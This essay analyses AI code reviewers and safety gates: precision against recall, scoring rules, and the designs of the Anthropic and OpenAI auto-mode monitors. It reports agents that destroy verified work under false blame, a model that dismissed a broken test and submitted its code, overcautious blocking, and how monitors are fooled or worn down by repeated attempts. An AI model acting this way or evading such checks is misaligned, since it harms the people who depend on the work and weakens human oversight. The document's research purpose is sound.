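Better tools and training reduced both false alarms and missed defects. When GPT-5 could see only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole codebase and permission to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. A company should probably try this before it accepts missing real defects in exchange for fewer false alarms.

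OpenAI takes the opposite approach when it trains models to write code. Its automatic checks are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues consider over-sensitivity acceptable in this setting. The formula helps explain this, because nobody has to read a false alarm during training, so V and F are tiny. If they were equivalent to 0.1 minutes and one minute, the threshold for a 300-minute defect would be about 0.4%, the same as for the grave defect at a gate staffed by people. The checks can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real work often has to guess what the author intended.

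Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single verifier used for both jobs could fail at both. A model trained too hard against an over-sensitive verifier may learn to write overcautious code. A company that used such a verifier as a gate would also see frequent rejections, even if nobody intended to obstruct the work.

### Why the share of comments acted on is not precision

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. The share was 46% for code written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent and 53% for code written by people. More than 80% of the reactions users left on comments were positive, though most people presumably leave no reaction.

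The share of comments that were wrong could be higher or lower than 47.3%. Authors ignore correct comments when the problem is minor, when they plan to fix it later or when they wrote the code that way on purpose. They also act on wrong comments, especially if complying is quicker than arguing. OpenAI's authors often used the company's coding agent to help them respond, and agents seem particularly willing to change correct code.

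A reviewer's acceptance rate can be much lower than its precision. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of developers' replies, analysed 31,073 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit, along with the replies, from 239 GitHub projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. Among comments about how the code functions, they rejected only 35.8% as invalid, a category that includes redundant and irrelevant suggestions as well as false ones. About another fifth of these comments didn't fit the developers' intentions or usual practices. A reviewer with an acceptance rate of around 36% could therefore have a precision of well over 60%.

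These figures probably don't represent all of CodeRabbit's comments. Only 9% of its comments in those projects received a reply, and developers who agree with a comment may just fix the code without answering. The data also end in September 2025. Still, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) found a similar pattern in developers' responses to comments by AI agents. Developers defended the design as intentional in 112 discussions and called the suggestion incorrect in 67.

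Other companies report different measures under similar names. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a resolution rate of nearly 40% for an AI reviewer at Google, while Alenezi cites one of 73.8% at the appliance maker Beko. The difference doesn't mean that Beko's reviewer is almost twice as accurate. Alenezi warns that closing a comment doesn't show that anyone fixed the problem.

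To measure precision, someone has to check a random sample of the comments, including those that the authors ignored.

### What false objections do to correct work

In the examples so far, a false objection wastes 30 minutes. It can do far more harm if the author responds with an edit that breaks something that worked, as some edits in Farrag's study did.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAVE-BENCH, a benchmark of 365 tasks that measures how often AI agents wrongly change correct work. In each task, the agent either takes over correct work with records that support it or does the work itself and verifies it. It then encounters a false claim or a misleading sign that the work has caused a problem. The agent can't access the facts needed to check this, for example because they are in another company's system, so it should leave the work alone and ask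 for the missing evidence. The benchmark measures the damage by replaying later events on whatever the agent leaves behind.

In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch. No replacement exists, so removing it would disable the site's encrypted connections. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this but still removed the certificate.

Of the 14 models tested in the coding tool Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 harmed correct work least often, in 12.5% of its runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 most often, in 60.06%. The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The stronger models often harmed correct work after citing the evidence that supported it. Claude Opus 5 did this in 59% of the runs in which it did damage.

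In the benchmark, accusations that seemed to come from an authority did more harm on average than those using any other kind of pressure. A reviewer with the power to block is also an authority, so an AI author may be especially likely to give in to one. But the benchmark's accusations were designed to invite a destructive change, so ordinary review comments should do less damage.

This matters most for the argument that grave harms justify low precision. Suppose the work under review protects against a loss of 10,000 minutes, and a false objection has a 5% chance of making the author break that protection. F then rises by 500 minutes, and the threshold rises from 0.4% to about 5%. If the chance is 50%, the threshold is about 34%. A reviewer that raises every remote suspicion about a safeguard could therefore make it less reliable.

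Mao and colleagues tested three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, running each model in four different agent programs:

| Remedy | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| A standing rule that the agent needs new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work | 13.2% |
| A block on irreversible actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms | 11.9% |
| The same block, active only when the agent seems to be accepting false blame or ignoring evidence | 10.8% |

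These are large improvements, but every accusation in CAVE-BENCH is false. An agent that ignored all criticism would get a perfect score, so the results don't measure how many valid objections the remedies would suppress.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested both valid and mistaken criticism. In one set of coding tasks, four Gemini models made needless edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints. Most of these edits were probably harmless, since mistaken complaints led to broken requirements only 5.0% and 7.9% of the time in the two models with published figures. Telling an agent to stand firm was a poor solution. In a small test, such rules led one model to leave its code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports.

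A better solution was to have the agent write down its main claims, evidence and confidence before it read the criticism. Bui tried this on finished reports and calculations. Agents that wrote this record first spoiled 12.0% of the correct ones after mistaken criticism, compared with 54.7% without the record. They fixed 23 of the 25 flawed ones after valid criticism, compared with 24 without it. Writing the same record after reading the criticism helped much less, with agents still spoiling 45.3% of the correct ones.

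Bui also gives a formula for weighing the two errors:

loss = ½ × (c_break × share of correct work broken + c_miss × share of defects left unfixed).

Here c_break is the harm from breaking correct work and c_miss is the harm from leaving a defect. On these figures, writing the record first is better unless a missed defect does more than about 11 times as much harm as breaking correct work. That number is very rough, because it depends on a difference of one flawed report. The formula also assumes that half of the criticism is valid. Late in a long block, when more of the objections are likely to be false, the harm from breaking correct work should count for more.

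Acting on even a reasonable objection can make correct work worse. In *How AI code review can make correct code worse*, the AI company Imbue tested a reviewer on code that already passed all its tests. The reviewer raised issues on eight of 15 solved tasks. Six were requests for more tests, and two were real problems or possible edge cases. After another agent addressed the comments, the code for one of the 15 tasks was worse. With so few tasks, the true rate of such damage could be from about 1% to 30%.

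Imbue blames the agent that made the fixes for going beyond what the reviewer asked. In one example, the reviewer asked only for tests of a correct fix to a colour-conversion bug. Claude Sonnet added the tests but also rewrote the rounding code, which broke an existing test. It dismissed the failure as unrelated and submitted the code.

Longer comments made this worse for the weaker model. Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when it received the full comments and 19 when it received only summaries. The stronger Claude Opus changed 11 lines with full comments and 9 with summaries. Telling the agent to fix an issue only when it was confident eliminated Sonnet's worst failures. That instruction seems like a sensible default for minor comments, but at a safety gate, any serious objection that the author skips still needs to go to someone else.

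### How people respond to frequent alarms

False alarms can lead people to ignore true ones as well. Anthropic published an unusually large test of this in August 2026, using the prompts that ask a person to approve a coding agent's next command. Prompting for every command flags all the dangerous ones, but nearly all of the warnings concern harmless commands.

Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused.

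The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue may explain this decline, but it can't fully explain the misses, since the testers let through more than four fifths of the dangerous commands even early on. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its classifier does better than people do.

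Its data from real use suggest that many people don't read the prompts closely either. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans give people more to disagree with, so fatigue may account for only part of the difference. About 62% of users have also at some point turned off the permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands.

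The problem is much older than AI. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a paper on how people become habituated when they review code with AI, cites Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) on how false alarms weaken people's reactions to later warnings. It also cites Lee and See (2004) on designing automation that people trust neither too much nor too little.

False alarms affect junior and senior developers differently. *ConceptRM* (2026) warns that junior developers may accept a confident but false comment, while senior developers spend a lot of effort disproving it. Junior developers who accept such a comment then make needless changes.

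A reviewer that finds fewer defects can sometimes get more of them fixed, because people start ignoring a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Suppose a company's work contains 100 serious defects. A noisy reviewer reports 90, but people are so used to its false alarms that they act on only half of these reports, so 45 defects get fixed. A quieter reviewer reports 60 and people act on 90% of them, so 54 get fixed. These numbers are invented, but a company could measure how often people act on true reports by including known defects among the reviewer's reports and recording what share of those defects people act on.

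### When to favour precision and when to catch everything

Precision should usually come first when people have to check each objection by hand, mistakes are easy to undo, and other tests will catch some of what the reviewer misses. Most ordinary code review meets these conditions. Precision matters even more if the author is an AI agent that tends to change correct work when challenged.

The total number of objections matters too. A person with 40 hours a week can check at most 240 objections at 10 minutes each. Beyond that, checking one objection takes time away from another, even if both are above the threshold. The volume of AI-written reports to the curl project may have created this problem. A real security flaw in curl could do serious harm, so if there had been only a few reports, checking them might have been worth the effort even with fewer than 5% confirmed.

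The case for catching every defect is strongest when the harm would be irreversible, the reviewer is the last check before it, and the objections are few enough to manage and easy to test. A plan to test a dangerous model probably meets the first two conditions. A company might review only a few such plans a year, so it can spend days on objections that are mostly false. The CAVE-BENCH results suggest, though, that the plan's author shouldn't change any safeguard until someone has confirmed the objection.

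A company can easily end up with a reviewer that is too lenient for this kind of work. False alarms annoy people immediately, while a missed defect may go unnoticed for months, so complaints will tend to push the reviewer towards approval. Trębacz warns that relying on measures from everyday use could favour what is easy to measure over the worst cases. Developers at OpenAI have also started to rely on the reviewer to verify their code. If people stop checking the code themselves, every defect the reviewer misses does more harm.

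A reviewer can use different thresholds for different harms. In the logging case, it could report even a remote chance that access keys will leak, but mention a style problem only when it is sure and the fix is worth making. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who makes a similar distinction. The engineer uses automatic approval for most work but checks each action by hand when an agent can change live infrastructure, weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. Checking by hand probably works better in a short, risky session than for hundreds of routine prompts.

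The same reasoning can help the manager decide whether to run the full-load test from round six. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the change loses entries under full load, which would create 3,000 minutes of extra work for the company. If the test takes an engineer 240 minutes and a false alarm takes another 30, the test is worth running when the chance of lost entries is above 270/3,030, or about 9%. The 10% chance is just high enough, as long as the extra delay does almost no harm. A 5% chance would be too low, unless the missing entries could hide something much worse than 3,000 minutes of extra work.

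## Setting the reviewer's incentives

Once a company has decided how many false alarms it will accept to avoid a missed defect, it has to get the reviewer to behave accordingly. An AI reviewer has incentives in a loose sense. If a developer trains a model on some score, or tries several models and prompts and keeps whichever scores best, the resulting reviewer will be good at scoring well, whether or not it is good at reviewing.

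### Five scores and how they go wrong

The logging company could score its reviewer on any of these:

| Score | What it encourages | How the principal would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objections | Trivial or invented faults, and one problem split into several | Acceptable controls attract about as many objections as defective ones |
| Objections the author accepts | Requests that are easier to satisfy than to dispute | Authors accept nearly everything, but an independent check finds many objections false or outside the standard |
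| Number of approvals | Letting defects through | Defective controls pass |
| Incidents avoided | Blocking anything doubtful and describing remote disasters | The reviewer calls more and more of its objections severe, and checks rarely bear this out |
| Author satisfaction | Keeping quiet about unwelcome problems | The reviewer withdraws objections although neither the work nor the evidence has changed |

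If the company had scored reviewers by the number of accepted objections, the reviewer in the logging case would have received as much credit for asking for needless signatures as for pointing out the exposed access keys.

A safety team would probably prefer to count the incidents a reviewer prevents, but nobody can observe those. The company would instead count the incidents that did happen and blame the reviewer for letting them through, which would give a perfect record to a reviewer that blocks everything.

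Author satisfaction has some value, because authors notice when an objection is wrong. But they can't complain about a defect that nobody has found.

These are predictions, and we lack direct comparisons of AI reviewers trained on the five scores. The best evidence on how rewards affect people who look for faults comes from bug bounties.

### What happened to curl's bug bounty

The file-transfer program curl has perhaps 30 billion installations. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), its founder writes that the bounty programme paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities from April 2019. In the programme's earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. That share fell below 5% in 2025, which led curl to end the bounty in January 2026.

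The programme paid only for reports that curl's own team had confirmed, so it rewarded accepted objections under nearly ideal conditions. But a wrong report cost the sender almost nothing. If a confirmed report earns R and writing one costs c, a report is worth sending whenever its chance of confirmation is above c/R. curl paid about $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability, so a report that takes $50 worth of someone's time is worth sending at about a 4% chance of confirmation. If AI cuts the cost to $1, a 0.1% chance is enough.

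curl tried milder remedies first. According to LWN, a Linux news site, it asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's conclusion that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

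Reports improved quickly after the payments stopped. By April, the share of reports that were confirmed was back to 15–16%, although reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had been "practically gone" since the spring.

It's hard to tell how much of this was due to ending the bounty, because AI tools were improving over the same months. Google's experience suggests that better tools weren't enough by themselves. Its paid open-source programme stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities on October 1, 2026, because of a surge in mostly invalid automated submissions (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Apple limited how many reports a researcher could have open (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports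 After AI Slop Flood*). But the paid programmes for Ruby, Node and Rails saw no meaningful rise in reports during the year when curl's soared, so money can't be the whole explanation either.

Rewards can also work as intended. In July 2024 Google raised its bug bounties by up to 200% for the highest-impact flaws, and *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that Google then received more high-value reports.

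Reviewers seem to exaggerate even without a bounty. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 findings identified a real problem, but only five met curl's definition of a vulnerability, which the project had recently tightened. A company that rewards its reviewer for true objections should also check whether each objection identifies a breach of the acceptance standard.

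The reviewer's own severity label is a poor basis for rewarding it. Stenberg writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

### Penalising only the misses

Governments have a similar problem with money laundering. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and US authorities fined AmSouth Bank $50 million and Riggs Bank $25 million for failing to do so. But nobody fines a bank for reporting a legal transaction. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how these incentives affect banks' reports.

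In the model, the bank sees an imperfect warning sign, and the government sees only whether the bank filed a report. Suppose 1% of transactions are money laundering and the sign is right 90% of the time. A transaction with a warning sign then has an 8.3% chance of being money laundering, and one without has a 0.11% chance. Suppose also that a report costs the bank $50, and that the government catches 10% of unreported laundering and fines the bank F each time. The bank will report a transaction if

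chance of laundering × 10% × F > $50.

If the fine is below $6,000, the bank reports nothing. Between $6,000 and about $446,000, it reports only the transactions with a warning sign, which is what the government wants. Above that, it reports everything, so the government can no longer learn anything from the reports.

Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $450 fee would raise the upper limit to about $4.5 million. The model also implies that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates those crimes more, so a bank that stays silent is already more likely to get caught.

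US data up to 2006 fit the model, with fines and reports rising while prosecutions fell, although other things may have changed too. Later evidence from Italy is more favourable to enforcement. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led banks to file more reports, and not just low-quality ones. The two findings are compatible, since more pressure can help a bank that was reporting too little.

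If a developer penalises an AI reviewer heavily for missed defects but not at all for false alarms, the reviewer will object to nearly everything.

Other parts of the model fit less well. A bank can't put everything it knows into a short report, but an AI reviewer can attach its evidence and a probability to each objection. A gate that turns every objection into a rejection discards that information. A company can also save exactly what the reviewer saw and rerun the review, whereas it is hard to reconstruct later why a bank was or wasn't suspicious. A penalty changes the reviewer only if someone retrains or replaces it, while a fine can change a bank's behaviour at any time.

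### Scoring stated probabilities

A better approach is to have the reviewer state the probability q that each objection is correct. Someone then checks the objection, and the reviewer receives a penalty of

(q − x)²,

where x is 1 if the objection was correct and 0 if it wasn't. This is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that honest probabilities get the best score on average.

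Suppose that objections of a certain kind are correct 70% of the time:

| Stated probability | Penalty if correct | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

In general, if the true probability is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The reviewer's stated probability doesn't affect the first term, and the second term is zero only when q equals p. Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were the distance between q and x, a reviewer who believed the probability was 70% would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the reviewer would do better by exaggerating.

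The rule works only if someone checks what happened. If the company counts unchallenged objections as correct, a reviewer can get a perfect score by stating 100% for claims that nobody can test. If it counts the author's acceptance as the outcome, the reviewer will learn to predict what authors accept. The checker should also choose objections at random, because if the company checks only those with a stated probability of at least 50%, the reviewer can avoid every penalty by stating 49%.

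Scoring only the objections also creates bad incentives. If the company adds up the penalties, the reviewer does best by raising no objections. If the company averages them, the reviewer can improve its score by adding obvious objections, such as that the log entries have no signatures.

The company can avoid both problems by asking for probabilities on every submission, including those the reviewer would approve. In the logging case, the reviewer would state the probability that a crash could lose entries and the probability that an access key could reach the log. If it gave 2% for a breach that turned out to exist, its penalty would be 0.96. Someone must also check approved work, but control submissions can supply many of the answers.

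Small exaggerations are hard to detect. Stating 80% when the true probability is 70% adds only 0.01 to the average penalty. Over 100 independent objections, a reviewer that exaggerated this much would score better than an honest one about 11% of the time by luck.

### Reading a calibration table

The same records show how far to trust the reviewer's probabilities. The company groups past objections by stated probability and compares each group with the share that turned out to be correct. Here is an invented example with 200 checked objections:

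| Average stated probability | Objections | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| 80% | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 30% | 20 | 11 | 55% |

The reviewer is badly overconfident in the top row. With 80 objections, the 95% range for the true share is about 59% to 79%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The bottom row suggests that the reviewer is underconfident about its weaker objections, but there are only 20 of them, so the range is wide, at 34% to 74%.

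The manager should also look at how much the last column varies. Here it runs only from 70% to 55%, so the stated probabilities are little help in telling which objections are correct. A reviewer that stated 65% every time would be perfectly calibrated and have a lower average penalty (0.23 against 0.26), but it wouldn't help the manager decide which objections to take seriously. A much better reviewer would state 95% for half of its objections and 35% for the rest, and 95% of the first group and 35% of the second would turn out to be correct. Its average penalty would be 0.14.

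If the company has enough data, it should make a separate table for late rounds, when objections are less likely to be correct. A reviewer that is as confident in round seven as in round one will look overconfident in that table, even if its overall table looks good.

### Separating the finder, the checker and the decider

A reviewer doesn't have to be impartial to be useful. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organisation might prefer people who argue for one side. In its model, an organisation can move in either of two directions or stay put, and it can base pay only on that decision. An investigator who looks for evidence on both sides may find some for each. The organisation then stays put, just as it would if the investigator had found nothing, so it can't easily reward thorough work. Two advocates, each paid when their own side wins, have a clear reason to search.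 The later *Partisan Advocates* also allows pay to depend on the information provided, and concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

The saving on pay matters little for AI, since an AI will search for faults without a fee. The advocacy model also assumes that advocates can hide evidence but not forge it, while AI reviewers sometimes invent faults. It also requires a capable advocate on each side, and an AI author that changes correct work whenever someone criticises it, as many did in the tests by Mao and colleagues, is a poor advocate for approval.

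What does carry over is that someone else should make the decision. A reviewer that both argues for rejection and controls the gate is like a prosecutor who also delivers the verdict. The company could divide the work like this:

- **The finder** looks for breaches of the standard. Its score depends on how many confirmed breaches it finds, with a small deduction for each false objection.
- **The checker**, preferably a different model from the finder, tests each objection and gives a probability that it is correct. The company scores these probabilities by squared error on objections whose truth it already knows, so the checker gains nothing by favouring either side.
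- **The decider** is the principal, or someone the principal appoints, who answers for both the delays and the defects that get through.

### Whether a safety lead helps

A drawback of dividing the work is that each agent may leave a problem to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found this in *Aligning AI Teams*, which compared single agents with teams of nine, a project manager and eight coders running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible.

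The teams' software usually caught fewer cases than the single agents' did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and less likely to fix it when they saw it missing patients.

The researchers then tried several remedies, including making one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program, and having the project manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. The table gives the average gain over an ordinary team across five models, along with results for a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

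| | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles that were not misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +26 points | +1.5 points (not significant) |
| Safety specification | +15 points | +5 points |
| Both | +32 points | +8.5 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24 points | +12 points |

Requiring reviewers to approve each coder's work before it counted as finished did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions focused on safety. The safety lead could edit any file but had no special power to block the others' work. The study therefore supports giving one agent responsibility for safety and the means to fix problems, which is different from giving it a veto.

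The study did not measure needless blocking. Its safety score for the sepsis task was the share of cases caught, so a program that treated every patient would have scored 100%. A separate cost score would have revealed this overcaution in the finished program, but not how often an agent blocked good work. The researchers also excluded runs that failed or ran out of time, so the results could be missing teams that got stuck in endless review. A company that appoints a safety lead should use control submissions to measure the lead's false alarm rate, as it would for any other reviewer.

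### Whether penalties silence a reviewer

Many safety teams would worry that a reviewer penalised for false alarms will stop mentioning real dangers. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) gives this worry some support. It models rules that bug bounty platforms have introduced to deter worthless reports, such as deposits and compulsory demonstrations. These rules also make reporting harder for genuine researchers, but don't affect attackers, who don't use the platforms.

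In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to nine. If reports cost nothing to process, the software company's total cost rises by 9%, because attackers find more flaws first. The rules save the company money only if handling reports is expensive enough, and the break-even handling cost is higher for companies that would lose more from an attack. The model includes no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of the rules.

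Compulsory demonstrations can also go wrong in practice. Oyama and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which reported leaked private keys. The people handling the reports closed them without a bounty because they wanted proof that would have required an actual attack.

The model also shows how a company could fail to notice the damage. As researchers leave, each remaining researcher succeeds more often, so the platform's statistics improve. Similarly, a reviewer that stops raising doubtful objections will have higher precision even if it misses more defects. A company that introduces a penalty for false alarms should therefore test the reviewer on defective controls before and after the change, and withdraw the penalty if the miss rate rises too much.

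A flat penalty for false objections would discourage the reviewer from raising unlikely but serious risks. If it gains one point for a correct objection and loses one for a false one, it maximizes its score by objecting only when it is more than 50% sure. It would then say nothing about a 5% chance that a dangerous model could escape from its test network.

Under squared error, the reviewer can report that 5% chance and receive a penalty of only 0.0025 if the danger turns out not to exist. But the rule gives it little reason to speak up. If the true chance is 5%, the average penalty is 0.0475 for stating 5% and 0.05 for stating zero. The company can multiply the penalties for the gravest breaches by, say, 100, as long as it decides in advance which breaches those are and doesn't rely on the reviewer's severity labels. It can also use the logarithmic rule, which is also proper and sets the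 penalty at −ln(the probability the reviewer gave to what actually happened). With the same true chance, the average penalty is then 0.20 for stating 5% and 0.35 for stating 0.1%, so dismissing a rare danger adds much more to the reviewer's penalty.

It also helps if the reviewer can report a concern without blocking the work. In round six of the logging case, the reviewer could have given the manager a probability that the change would lose entries under full load, instead of rejecting the change.

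## Ending the block or upholding it

The manager of the logging project now has a record of every objection, the reviewer's results on control submissions, and some idea of what another round of review would achieve. But the reviewer can keep rejecting the change and the author can keep resubmitting it, so someone has to end the dispute.

### Who decides, and what they can decide

The decision belongs to the principal, or to someone the principal named before the review began. If the possible harm is grave, a second person who isn't responsible for the deadline should also have to agree.

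The decision should rest on the exact version under review, the acceptance standard and the date of any change to it, the record of objections, the test output and the reviewer's results on controls, and less on what the two agents say in their own defence. Anthropic designed the classifier in auto mode to read the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because an agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When the company tried adding those explanations and the results of the commands, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

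The principal has five main options, and can combine them:

| Outcome | When it fits | Logging case |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold the block | A verified breach remains, or evidence is missing and the harm could be grave | The full-load test loses entries |
| Narrow the work | The dispute concerns only part of it | Use batches only for agents that write few log entries |
| Approve with conditions | The remaining risk is small, or someone can watch for it | Keep the old log running alongside the new one for two weeks |
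| Replace the reviewer | It rejects sound controls or keeps changing the standard | A different model reviews this version |
| Override with written reasons | The objection is false or outside the standard, and the reviewer won't withdraw it | The demand for a log that survives the loss of every disk |

If the company replaces the reviewer, the disputed change still needs approval. The company should choose the new reviewer by its results on controls, before that reviewer sees the change. A company that tries one reviewer after another until one approves will eventually find a lenient one.

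Correcting the reviewer's information is sometimes enough to end a block. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how an organisation can list the code repositories, storage and domains it trusts, so that the classifier doesn't treat them as external. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends changing the sandbox if too many routine actions need review by OpenAI's monitor, instead of teaching the monitor to approve them.

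### When the evidence doesn't settle it

If the possible harm is small and easy to undo, the principal can reasonably approve the work unless someone has verified a breach. If the harm could be grave or permanent, the work should stay blocked until someone has verified that it is safe on the disputed point. Either way, a person has to decide, and the work stays blocked until they do.

The harm has to be reversible, not just the change. An engineer could remove the new logging code in minutes, but that wouldn't bring back lost entries. Running the old log alongside the new one would let the company recover them, though it would have to pay for both. Running both logs wouldn't help with exposed access keys, which the company would have to replace.

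A delay can also do permanent harm, for example when the blocked work is an urgent security fix. The principal then has to compare the harm from a faulty fix with the harm from having no fix.

### Claude Code auto mode

Two companies have published enough about their monitors to show how such a system can handle repeated rejections. In Anthropic's auto mode, edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files go ahead without review. Most other actions go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons about it before deciding.

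Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it lets through about a ninth of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

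In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly labelled it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to fix this, but every change made the results worse overall.

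After these tests, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier with artificial examples. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17%.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way to do the task. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and hands over to a person. If no person is available, it ends the run.

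A single denial is weak evidence of danger. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would block 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones out of every 100,000, so only 17% of the blocked actions would be dangerous. It therefore makes sense to let the agent continue after one denial. But if the classifier's errors were independent, it would block three harmless actions in a row only about once in 16 million times. Three denials in a row almost certainly mean that the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, or that the classifier keeps making the same mistake about this particular job, and a person can find out which.

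The limit of 20 is easier to reach by accident. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would get about 20 false denials in 5,000 harmless actions.

### Codex Auto-review

In Auto-review, a separate agent answers requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to act outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues tested it on requests from OpenAI's own staff that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them.

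To measure how many dangerous actions it catches, they relied on artificial cases:

| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Attacks that plant instructions in material the agent reads, aimed at running code or stealing data | 99.3% |
| A hard set of monitoring problems, counting a run as caught if the reviewer denied any action in it | 96.1% |

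When the planted-instruction test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the share caught fell to 90.2%. The researchers say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

OpenAI's monitor missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's missed 17%, but these rates aren't comparable because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used real ones. The false alarm rates aren't comparable either, since OpenAI's 0.9% covers only requests to leave the sandbox. Some of the denials counted as false alarms may also have been right, because users approve dangerous requests too.

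After a denial, the system tells Codex why and instructs it not to seek the same result by another route. Codex may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask. According to OpenAI, the system interrupts Codex after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn (its work on one user message). If the reviewer runs out of time, the action isn't approved, but the system tells Codex that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

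Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also wouldn't reliably stop a model that hid its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### Why a gate should never approve by default

Neither system approves an action because the agent has asked often enough. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions and judges each attempt independently. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

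1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 65% for ten attempts. The table also shows the result for a 17% miss rate, and for harmless actions with a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Attempts allowed | Harmful action gets through (10% miss rate) | Harmful action gets through (17% miss rate) | Harmless action gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 17% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 31% | 99% |
| 3 | 27% | 43% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 84% | Nearly 100% |

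On a second attempt, the reviewer approves most of the harmless actions it wrongly blocked. Further attempts mainly help harmful actions get approved, which is a good argument for a low limit on attempts.

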